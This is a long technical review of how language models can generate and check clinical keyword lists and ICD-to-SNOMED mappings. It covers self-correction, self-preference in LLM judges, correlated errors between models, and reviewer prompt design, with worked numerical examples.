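A second pass needs fewer model calls if it covers only the doubtful items. Dymshyts, Ostropolets and Schuemie (2026) describe such a system in *LLMs can support automated mapping of ICD to SNOMED concepts*. They checked 715 existing translations from the mental health chapter of ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10. OpenAI's o3 labelled each SNOMED CT concept as equal to the original code, more general, more specific, a mixture of both, or incorrect, and gave its confidence. High-confidence labels were final. For the rest, the system showed the model its earlier label and confidence and prompted it to reconsider. If the label changed, a third call repeated the original prompt, and the system used the majority label.

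An expert who reviewed the results corrected 17 labels, all on the use of psychoactive substances, where the model had confused harmful use, abuse and disorders related to use. Dymshyts and colleagues do not report the model's confidence on these 17, so the second pass may have missed the errors or may never have taken place. A model can confuse two terms and still report high confidence, and a system that runs a second pass only when confidence is low will then miss the error.

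Their presentation shows some second verdicts in examples from the neurology chapter. Eight of these examples went to a second call, and the label changed in four. For instance, the model first called "Senile dementia of the Lewy body type" more specific than "Neurocognitive disorder with Lewy bodies", then twice called them equal. The first answer is arguably better, because "senile" restricts the diagnosis to old age. In another example, the model judged the SNOMED CT concept more general in two of three calls, but the final label is "equal". The examples are not a random sample and have no expert labels, so they show that a second request often changes a doubtful verdict but not that it improves it.

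### One model flags, another filters

In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) tested a different arrangement on medical guidelines, which are much longer than term lists and contain many kinds of error. In December 2025, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read 28 recently updated German cancer guidelines and list suspected errors. OpenAI's o4-mini-high then verified and filtered that list. Two raters independently checked the remaining flags and settled their disagreements by discussion.

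The process found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, mostly grammatical mistakes and misspelt medical words such as the names of chemotherapy protocols. It also found content errors in most guidelines. None was severe by the researchers' definition, but several were moderate, meaning they could affect patient care indirectly. One was a mistake in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukemia. This error could have made a high-risk patient look low-risk and changed their first treatment. Another was a maintenance therapy described as "off-label" although regulators had recently approved that use.

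Knauer and colleagues write that their findings demonstrate high precision, but the main article does not report how many flags the raters rejected. The share of flags that were real is therefore unclear, both for formal errors and for errors of content. The raters probably did not have to work through a great many false alarms, because checking took 10 to 15 minutes per guideline, or less than a minute for each formal error.

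The catch rate is also unknown, as the researchers acknowledge, because nobody searched the guidelines for errors that the models had missed. The second model's task was to verify and filter Gemini's list, so an error that Gemini missed would normally never reach the raters. Seeing Gemini's list first could also have biased the second model toward agreeing with it, a risk the researchers call anchoring bias.

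An invented example shows the effect of filtering. A document contains 20 errors. The first model flags 15 of them and 10 correct passages. The second model keeps 14 of the real errors and 2 of the false alarms. The share of flags that are real rises from 60% to 88%, but the share of errors caught falls from 75% to 70%. The five errors the first model missed stay in the document.

Researchers can measure a catch rate by planting errors. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports a test of the same two models on simulated hospital discharge summaries. Gemini found 97.8% of the planted errors and o4-mini-high found 87.8%, while cancer specialists found 47.8% on average. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and finding a wrong laboratory value in a summary is a different task from finding a doubtful search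 term.

The share of errors caught depends on how the two models are combined. If both models read every summary and a person checks whatever either one flags, the combined catch rate is at least 97.8%. If an error counts only when both models find it, the rate is at most 87.8%. Using the second model to filter the first model's flags should lose fewer real errors than requiring both to find them, because confirming an error is easier than finding it. But unlike a second independent search, a filter cannot catch errors the first model missed.

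### Deleting wrong terms and finding missing ones

Reviewers of keyword lists face the same limit, since judging each term on a list can remove wrong terms but cannot add missing ones. Each right term that the reviewer flags by mistake makes the list less complete. If the researchers delete everything flagged, then:

recall after review = recall before review × (1 − false-flag rate)

In the earlier invented example of a 200-term list, deleting all 22 flagged terms raises precision from 85% to 90% but lowers recall from 77% to 73%, because 10 of the 22 were right. Even a reviewer that flagged only the 30 wrong terms, and all of them, would leave recall at 77%, with 50 terms still missing.

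To find missing terms, the reviewer has to write new ones or receive candidates from somewhere else. Any terms it writes can be wrong in all the ways the original terms could, so they need their own check. A single request to "correct and complete this list" does not provide that check.

The OHDSI workflows instead get candidates from the vocabulary. Swerdel's second pass could add concepts because the researchers had put descendants on the list, so the model only had to recognize them. The method can still miss concepts. The final set for obesity lacked "Childhood obesity", either because that concept never reached the model or because the model rejected it. A rejection would have been a mistake, since GPT-4o had been instructed to accept subtypes of a condition.

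Supplying candidates also lets a reviewer replace a wrong code instead of only deleting it. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a verifier that starts from a proposed code for a clinical note and adds other candidates. A language model scores them against the note, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Adding more candidates makes it more likely that the right code is among them, but also introduces near misses that make the choice harder.

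*Concept set critic for ATLAS/OMOP phenotypes*, posted on OHDSI's forum in July 2026, proposes a tool that would apply this idea to whole concept sets. The tool reports entries that look too broad, possible exclusions and missing concepts. Its language model can judge only candidates that a search has retrieved from the vocabulary, related concepts or patient data, so it cannot invent a code. The developer tried the tool on 15 concept sets and found that its optional model-driven step varied by about one concept between runs. This measures consistency, and the developer has not yet reported how many of the tool's findings are right.

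Free-text keywords have no hierarchy from which a reviewer can draw missing terms, so unless someone supplies a vocabulary or real notes, the reviewer has to write them from memory, as the generator did.

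## When the model reviews its own list

The easiest way to review a keyword list is to send it back to the model that wrote it and ask for a check. Research on this kind of self-review has mostly used mathematics, science questions and code, so applying its findings to clinical terms is an inference.

### Three reasons for failure

Suppose a model puts "pulmonary hypertension" on a list for high blood pressure, then approves the term when it reviews the list. It may lack the knowledge that these are separate diseases. It may have that knowledge, and state it correctly if asked, but not apply it to its own list. Or it may favor its own text and accept a term that it would have rejected on someone else's list. Each explanation predicts something different:

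| Reason | What happens to a wrong term | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | It approves the term in any conversation, whoever wrote it, and tends to write it again in new lists | Outside material or a clinician |
| It does not apply its knowledge to its own text | It approves the term on its own list but rejects it when asked about the term separately | A new conversation or separate questions |
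| It favors its own text | It approves its own wrong terms more often than equally plausible wrong terms from elsewhere | A different reviewer |

Researchers could test why a model misses errors in its own list by taking the terms that clinicians rejected, mixing them with wrong terms from other lists, and asking the model about each one in a new conversation. If the model rejects its own wrong terms there, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it missed them before. If it approves them but rejects the others, it may favor its own text, or it may lack knowledge about the particular terms it got wrong.

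### Self-correction without outside feedback

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on self-correction from 2023 and 2024, which was mostly discouraging. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Some of the reported successes had used the correct answers to guide the revision, which is a large advantage because a model that revises only its wrong answers cannot spoil the right ones.

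Stav and colleagues then tested five newer models and found that the benefit depends on the task. The largest gains came on a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a formula is true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 76% of them at first and 94% after a second pass. Each of the five models changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles.

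The second pass helped Claude Haiku much less on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Its score rose from 11% to 13.5%. The model corrected wrong answers on 11% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, so it lost more than three quarters of the answers it had originally got right. This looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. Two of the other models improved significantly on these questions, by about seven points each.

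Checking a keyword list for forbidden acronyms or duplicates resembles the logic puzzle, because the model can compare each term with the rule. Deciding whether "wheezing" indicates a sleep problem is more like the exam question, because the answer depends on medical knowledge and on the notes that researchers will search. A model reviewing its own list is therefore likely to be better at enforcing the rules than at judging the clinical content.

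A second pass can greatly improve a model's overall score while also making many of its correct answers wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open models, including Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. A second pass raised that model's score on school mathematics problems by 25.5 percentage points but also made 19.1% of its correct answers wrong. The equivalent in a keyword review is a high false-flag rate.

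Self-correction is more reliable when the model can use outside resources. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that rely on the model alone with methods that can also use resources such as a search engine, and tested one method, Reflexion, both ways. On questions that require combining several facts, the models averaged 80.8% without correction, 69.5% when they used Reflexion alone, and 88.0% when they used Reflexion with outside tools.

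Other methods did help without tools. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised the average from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so the first answers scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Some of the gain may come from giving the models a second chance to work through the question. Models already trained to reason at length gained little from extra correction.

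Language models often recheck their work before they answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that these rechecks mostly confirmed earlier steps and seldom corrected an error. A model's statement that it has double-checked every term on a list is therefore weak evidence that the list is right.

### How well models judge their own answers

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting that an answer contains an error, locating the error and correcting it. The last two steps are fairly easy for a keyword list. If the model checks each term separately, it has already located any error it detects, and the correction is usually to delete the term. The result therefore depends mainly on how well the model detects errors.

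Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested how well eight open models could judge whether their own answers to mathematics, science and commonsense questions were right. If a model judged its answer wrong, it tried to find the faulty step, rewrote the solution from that point and judged the new answer, for up to ten rounds. The models' judgments were correct between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the round.

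Overall accuracy stayed up in later rounds because the models flagged a growing share of the wrong answers, but they became much worse at recognizing right ones. This is probably partly due to selection. Answers that the model accepts leave the process, so the right answers that remain tend to be ones it has trouble recognizing. Similarly, if someone repeatedly asks a model to find more mistakes in a keyword list, a growing share of the terms it flags may be right.

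The first round is the better guide to a single review. When a model could see its full answer, it flagged on average 55% of its wrong answers and 11% of its right ones. If those rates applied to the invented list of 200 terms, 30 of them wrong, the model would flag about 17 wrong terms and 19 right ones, so deleting every flagged term would remove more right terms than wrong ones.

### Checking questions answered without the list in view

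A model that can see its own answer may repeat the reasoning that produced it. Samanta and colleagues therefore tried a variant based on an earlier method called Chain-of-Verification. The model reads its answer and writes up to five questions about the facts and calculations behind it. It then answers each question in a separate call that includes the original problem but not its earlier answer. Finally, it compares the earlier answer with its answers to the questions and gives a verdict.

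Researchers could adapt this to a single keyword. Suppose the term is "diabetes insipidus" on a list for high blood sugar:

1. The model sees the term and the study's definition, and writes questions such as "What causes diabetes insipidus?" and "What is the blood sugar level usually like in diabetes insipidus?"
2. Each question goes into a new conversation with the definition but without the list. The model should answer that the cause is a problem with vasopressin, a hormone that controls water balance, and that blood sugar is usually normal.
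3. The model receives the term again with both answers. Since neither answer connects the disease with high blood sugar, it should flag the term.

Open questions work better than yes-or-no questions. If asked "Is diabetes insipidus a type of diabetes?", the model may say yes because of the name, which would support the mistake. For an abbreviation, "What can 'CA' stand for in a hospital note?" should produce several meanings, while "Does 'CA' mean carcinoma?" may produce only one.

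For the models that Samanta and colleagues tested, the gain was small. The average catch rate rose from 55% to 59%, and the false-flag rate stayed at 11%. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Catch rate, answer in view | Catch rate, separate questions | False-flag rate, answer in view | False-flag rate, separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77% | 54% | 57% | 24% |
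| Llama 70B | 42% | 43% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen 14B | 21% | 52% | 3% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% | 85% | 8% | 4% |
| All eight models | 55% | 59% | 11% | 11% |

Qwen 14B approved nearly everything when its answer was in view, and using separate questions more than doubled its catch rate. The separate questions had the opposite effect on Llama 3B, which had been flagging more than half of its correct answers. For the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, they mainly reduced false flags.

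Separate questions cannot help if the model gives the same wrong answer to them. GPT-4o accepted vomiting as a sign of nausea in the work by Swerdel and colleagues, and it would probably do so again without the list in the prompt. The method also takes many calls. With five questions, each term needs seven calls, so a list of 200 terms needs 1,400. It may make more sense to reserve the method for common terms, where a mistake would affect many patients.

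### The same conversation or a new one

Starting a new conversation is a simpler way to separate the review from the first answer. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that contained 150 planted errors. The same model reviewed each piece in the original conversation or in a new one. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of flags that were real errors with the share of errors caught.

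| Review | F1 | Share of planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original conversation | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| A second time, in the original conversation | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| In a new conversation, with the original request | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| In a new conversation, without the request | 28.6% | 27.1% |

A review in a new conversation was clearly better than a second review in the original one, but not clearly better than a single review there. The result of the second comparison is fragile, because Song excluded one run of reviews done in the original conversation, whose records could not be verified, and including it would have made the difference statistically significant. A reviewer of a keyword list also needs the original request, because the right terms depend on the study's definition.

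Each review missed most of the errors. Song (2026) found in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that two reviews in new conversations together caught 42.7%, and that replacing one of them with a review by another model raised this to 56.7%. Planted errors test whether a model notices mistakes that someone has inserted into its text, but not whether it notices its own, which may come from gaps in its knowledge.

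Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied both kinds of error. Models without special training in reasoning often corrected a planted error in a user's message but missed the same error in their own reply, while reasoning models showed little of this difference. That fits the second explanation, in which a model has the knowledge but does not apply it to its own text. But when Tsui presented three small models' own errors as a user's, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them, though larger models may do better. A likely reason is that the small models lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

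### Self-preference

Several studies have found that models favor their own answers when they act as judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models compare their own answers with another model's without being told who wrote them. Strong models usually preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on a mathematics test and 73% on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

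This need not be favoritism. A model that has got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, or may find the same mistake convincing whoever made it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate these explanations. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and had it compare its own answer with a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model and repeated the comparison. The difference measures how much the judge favors its own text:

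excess self-preference = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

For example, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer on MMLU 65.4% of the time. That is 23.3 percentage points more often than it would have chosen another model's wrong answer (about 42%). On a mathematics test, it chose its own wrong answer 21.4% of the time, slightly less often than it would have chosen another model's.

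Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias. The remaining 10.4% was unevenly spread, and seven of the 11 models tested on MMLU still significantly favored their own wrong answers.

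Some of the judge's remaining preference for its own text could still reflect gaps in its knowledge. If the judge wrongly chose option B and the other model wrongly chose C, the judge may prefer B because B still looks correct to it, not because it wrote that answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so some of the preference for a model's own text is probably real.

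The closest clinical evidence comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers from all six, each in a new conversation and without being told who had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts 40% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 61% to 85% of its own.

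The two studies are compatible. *Verification Mirage* tested whether models are worse at catching their own errors, and Roytburg and colleagues asked how much of such a difference comes from models favoring their own text. A model can accept more of its own errors without favoritism, because the knowledge gap that produced an error also prevents the model from noticing it. Either way, errors stay in the keyword list, but hiding who wrote the list would only help with favoritism.

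Models also differ in whether they favor or disfavor their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between their own answers and others that two further models had scored as similar in quality. Eight favored their own answers, nine favored the other answers and three showed almost no preference. DeepSeek-V3.2 strongly favored its own answers, while an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, was one of the three with almost no preference. A result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

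Favoritism is probably a smaller problem for keyword lists than for the long answers in most of these studies, because a single term like "bedwetting" lacks the style that a model might recognize or prefer in a paragraph. If the review takes place in the original conversation, however, the context shows that the model wrote the list.

### Slips and errors of knowledge

Results from other tasks suggest that a model reviewing its own keyword list may catch slips but tends to miss errors of knowledge. A slip is a wrong term that the model would mark as wrong if asked about it separately. Slips can occur because the model sampled an unlikely word or was writing quickly through a long series of similar terms. An error of knowledge is a wrong term that the model would still mark as correct, such as "vomiting" on a list for nausea.

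Self-review and keeping only the terms that recur across several runs both remove mostly slips. Combining them may add less protection than it seems to, because the terms that pass one check are the most likely to pass the other.

In an invented example, a model repeatedly reviews a list containing 30 wrong terms, of which 20 are slips and 10 are errors of knowledge. Each review catches 75% of the remaining slips but only 10% of the errors of knowledge.

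| | Slips left | Errors of knowledge left | Total wrong terms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| After one review | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| After two reviews | about 1 | about 8 | about 9 |
| After three reviews | about 0 | about 7 | about 8 |

The first review removes more than half of the wrong terms and the third finds only one or two, but the list still contains seven or eight that the model is likely to keep approving. A researcher who sees so few removals in the third review might wrongly conclude that the list is nearly clean. Stronger models may make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors may survive review. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* hypothesizes that the errors stronger models still make are "deeper" and harder for them to correct.

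The same distinction applies to missing terms. If the model left out "tossing and turning" by chance, a second request for sleep terms may well produce it. But more requests are unlikely to help if the model does not associate a local abbreviation with the condition. That abbreviation will have to come from the notes or from someone who works with them.

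## Whether a different model gives an independent check

A different model will not favor a list for being its own, but it may still make the same mistakes as the generator. For this task, a reviewer is independent if it is no more likely to miss a wrong term because the generator wrote it. As with self-review, researchers can test this by comparing the reviewer's verdicts on the generator's wrong terms with its verdicts on wrong terms from other sources. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer approves 30% of the wrong terms in a mixed collection but 60% of those the generator wrote. Anyone relying on the 30% figure would expect half as many of the generator's errors to survive review as actually do.

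A second model from a different company is not necessarily an independent check. AI companies train on much of the same public text, and some use other companies' models to produce training data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes how Perplexity built its Decider model on Alibaba's Qwen, with training code that uses an OpenAI model to label some of the data. Models can also make the same mistake without any common origin. For example, "vomiting" is an easy term to list by mistake for nausea, and a model trained on entirely separate text might accept it too.

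### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM, which had 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

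Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face with other factors held equal. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5.5 points more of its wrong answers with a typical partner, over twice the difference for a shared company. The best models from two companies may therefore differ less in their errors than expected. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

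They also used the best model from each company to grade the others. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had chosen the same one. The judges underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. A weak reviewer may likewise flag correct terms as errors on a stronger generator's list.

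The 60% figure does not carry over directly to a keyword review. A reviewer marks each term either "right" or "wrong", so two reviewers who both misjudge a term always give the same wrong answer. The useful measure is how often they misjudge the same terms, compared with how often independent reviewers would.

Kim tested older models, from the time of Meta's Llama 3, but newer ones also share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Chen tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured the correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions. On a mixture of questions, the correlation averaged 0.53 for models from the same company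 and 0.46 for models from different companies. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

A model that works differently may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two kinds of judge in September and October 2026. Three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, explained each verdict in words. Two "decision models", the Decider and Jev, returned only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. All five graded material such as essays and chatbot replies against the same criteria. The researchers then checked the language models' verdicts on the items behind each decision model's 84 most confident errors. The language models repeated Jev's mistake in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

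These figures probably overstate the overlap for ordinary errors, since the language models repeated Jev's mistakes most often where Jev was most confident. On chatbot replies to health questions, they repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%. Some of the "errors" were also disputable. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those.

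A second model may also fail to give an independent check on borderline keywords. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If a study's definition does not specify whether a past illness counts, the generator and the reviewer both have to classify such keywords without a rule, and they may make the same choice.

### Shared failures on medical tasks

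The evidence closest to clinical keyword lists comes from a study of medical codes. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two Claude models matched phrases to SNOMED CT codes. Without a vocabulary to consult, the language models in the study produced invalid codes 18% to 54% of the time. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models were especially likely to invent codes for several of the same blood-test abbreviations, including MCH, MCV and RDW, which all describe red blood cells.

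*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) reports that, for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, exposure to an identifier was the strongest predictor of whether the model could link it to the right term. A code that seldom appears in published text is rare in every company's training data, so using a reviewer model from another company may not help.

Models can also agree on a wrong clinical answer. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combined models in groups of three to answer 200 radiology questions. All three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of the questions, so anyone who treated unanimous agreement as confirmation would have accepted those errors.

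*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, answered 2,005 questions about cancer care. On 845 of them (42.1%), the scoring program marked no model's answer "correct". The 42% figure counts every question that no model got right, whether or not the models made the same mistake. All nine models were marked "partial" on 481 of the 845 questions, and all nine were marked "incorrect" on only nine questions. The partial answers were mostly poor, but they could be poor in different ways, so one model might still have noticed another's mistake.

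The boundary also combines two kinds of question. For 419 questions based on published case reports, the expected answer was the treatment the doctors had given. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could miss this answer while giving sound advice. No model was marked correct on 66.4% of these questions, compared with 35.7% of the 1,586 questions based on treatment guidelines.

The same study gives some support to using several models. The best model alone answered 34.2% of the questions correctly. Adding two others raised the share that at least one model got right to 50.7%, and with all nine it was 57.9%. MiniMax M2.7 ranked only fifth on the guideline questions but correctly answered 57 questions that every other model got wrong. But someone has to know which model to believe to benefit from this.

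### Two reviewers on the same list

The invented list of 200 terms illustrates how much a second reviewer might catch. The first reviewer missed 18 of the list's 30 wrong terms (60%) and flagged 10 right ones. Suppose a second reviewer, working separately, has the same catch rate and false-flag rate.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. Applied to wrong terms, it is:

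joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) × √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two reviewers' miss rates, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. If the reviewers are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the joint miss rate is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which leaves 0.36 × 30 = 10.8 wrong terms. If their misses correlate at 0.6, the joint miss rate is 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.504, which leaves 15.1 wrong terms. The second reviewer then catches about three more wrong terms, compared with about seven if the reviewers are independent.

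Deleting every term that either reviewer flags also removes more correct terms. The table assumes that the reviewers' false flags are as correlated as their misses.

| Rule for deleting a term | Wrong terms left | Right terms lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 18.0 | 10.0 |
| Either of two flags it, independent reviewers | 10.8 | 19.4 |
| Either of two flags it, correlation 0.6 | 15.1 | 13.8 |
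| Both flag it, independent reviewers | 25.2 | 0.6 |
| Both flag it, correlation 0.6 | 20.9 | 6.2 |

If terms are deleted when either reviewer flags them, adding an independent second reviewer removes 7.2 more wrong terms but also 9.4 more right ones. If the reviewers are correlated, the second removes 2.9 more wrong terms and 3.8 more right ones. Deleting only the terms that both reviewers flag keeps more of the right terms, but leaves more wrong ones than a single reviewer would. It therefore makes more sense for a person to check the terms flagged by either reviewer before deleting any. The person would check about 39 terms with independent reviewers or 29 with correlated ones, compared with 22 with a single reviewer.

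A correlation of 0.6 is rather pessimistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate in meaning. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The average, 0.39, would leave 13.6 wrong terms in the example. Song's planted-error test allows a similar estimate. In one pair of reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses, which would leave 13.0 wrong terms.

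Each additional reviewer adds less than the one before. Kohli estimates that the nine judges together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Correlations between pairs can also underestimate how often a large group fails together. Chen gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations.

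Researchers can find some shared errors without a clinician by asking each reviewer about a statement and its opposite in separate calls. For example, one statement could be that "pulmonary hypertension" in a note indicates ordinary high blood pressure, and the other that it does not. If two reviewers accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes. The check misses errors that both reviewers make consistently, such as accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one.

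### What another model can add

Review by a different model may help because that model makes different mistakes and has some different knowledge. If the generator included a wrong term by chance, a different model is not especially likely to approve it. It may also recognize a drug or abbreviation that the generator confused with something else.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing new answers until a reviewer accepted one. The gain was largest when the reviewer came from a different model family and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

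The strongest reviewers in the study often checked weaker models from other families, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot. This may explain part of the advantage of reviewing across families. The gains were smaller on factual questions than in logic and mathematics. Most judgments about clinical keywords are factual, so a keyword review may benefit less than the overall results suggest.

A different reviewer also has its own gaps in knowledge. In Song's test, such gaps caused 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms, according to a keyword-based count. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a real tool or feature as nonexistent. A reviewer checking a keyword list could similarly mistake a new drug for an invented name if its training data predates the drug.

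### A stronger reviewer or a different family

A reviewing model's accuracy can matter more than its model family. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted differed much less, at 9.8% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. With another type of classifier, this share was slightly higher for different families. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so whether two models shared a family was a poor guide to how well they would work together.

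Song's results could also be due mainly to accuracy. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught more errors than two by Claude, but GPT-5.4 also scored higher than Claude individually. On the 29 pieces that allowed a fair comparison, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in a new conversation.

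The invented list shows when a stronger reviewer from the same family would be the better choice. Suppose the first reviewer misses 60% of the 30 wrong terms, and the researchers have two candidates for the second review. One is from the first reviewer's family and misses 30%. The other is from a different company, misses 60% and is fully independent. The stronger model misses nine wrong terms, so at most nine can remain after both reviews, even if the first reviewer missed all nine too. The independent model would leave 10.8 on average.

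If the stronger model missed 50% and had a correlation of 0.6, it would leave 13.4 wrong terms, so the independent model would be better. But if the model from the other company had a more realistic correlation of 0.3, it would leave 13.0, and the two would be nearly equal.

These miss rates have to be measured on the generator's own wrong terms, not on a general benchmark. Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems also tended to accept more wrong answers from models in their own family. A reviewer from the generator's family could therefore have the best benchmark score and still miss more of the errors on this list than the other candidates.

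## Writing the reviewer's prompt

The wording of a prompt can make the same model a much stricter reviewer. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked GPT-4o whether short programs met their written requirements. The model rejected 36% of the correct programs in one collection when it only had to answer yes or no, and 88% when it also had to explain each rejection and fix the program. Most of the evidence on reviewer prompts comes from code review, arithmetic, scientific papers and the scoring of clinical text. It shows which choices are likely to matter for keyword lists, but not how much they matter.

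### The definition and the threshold

The prompt should define the concept, list the main inclusions and exclusions, and describe the text that the researchers will search, so that the reviewer has a basis for judging borderline terms. It also needs a threshold for accepting a term. "Related to high blood pressure" would admit the name of any blood pressure drug, while "always means high blood pressure" would exclude almost everything. The 95% rule that Swerdel and colleagues used is one way to set the threshold. A threshold stricter than the one behind the reference standard will raise the false-flag rate, and a looser one will lower the catch rate.

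The best evidence that clearer questions help comes from a checklist study, *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026). Five language models answered 21 yes-or-no questions about how well 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder reported their statistics. Experts had already answered the same questions. The language models agreed with the experts least, only about 10% of the time, on whether a paper plotted the results of every statistical model it had tested. They often answered yes if they found a single plot, but the experts required plots for every statistical model.

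The researchers used such disagreements to rewrite the checklist. They replaced vague words with things a reader could observe, split double questions, removed "if so" follow-ups, and asked only about details normally found in a paper. Agreement between the models and the experts (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73.

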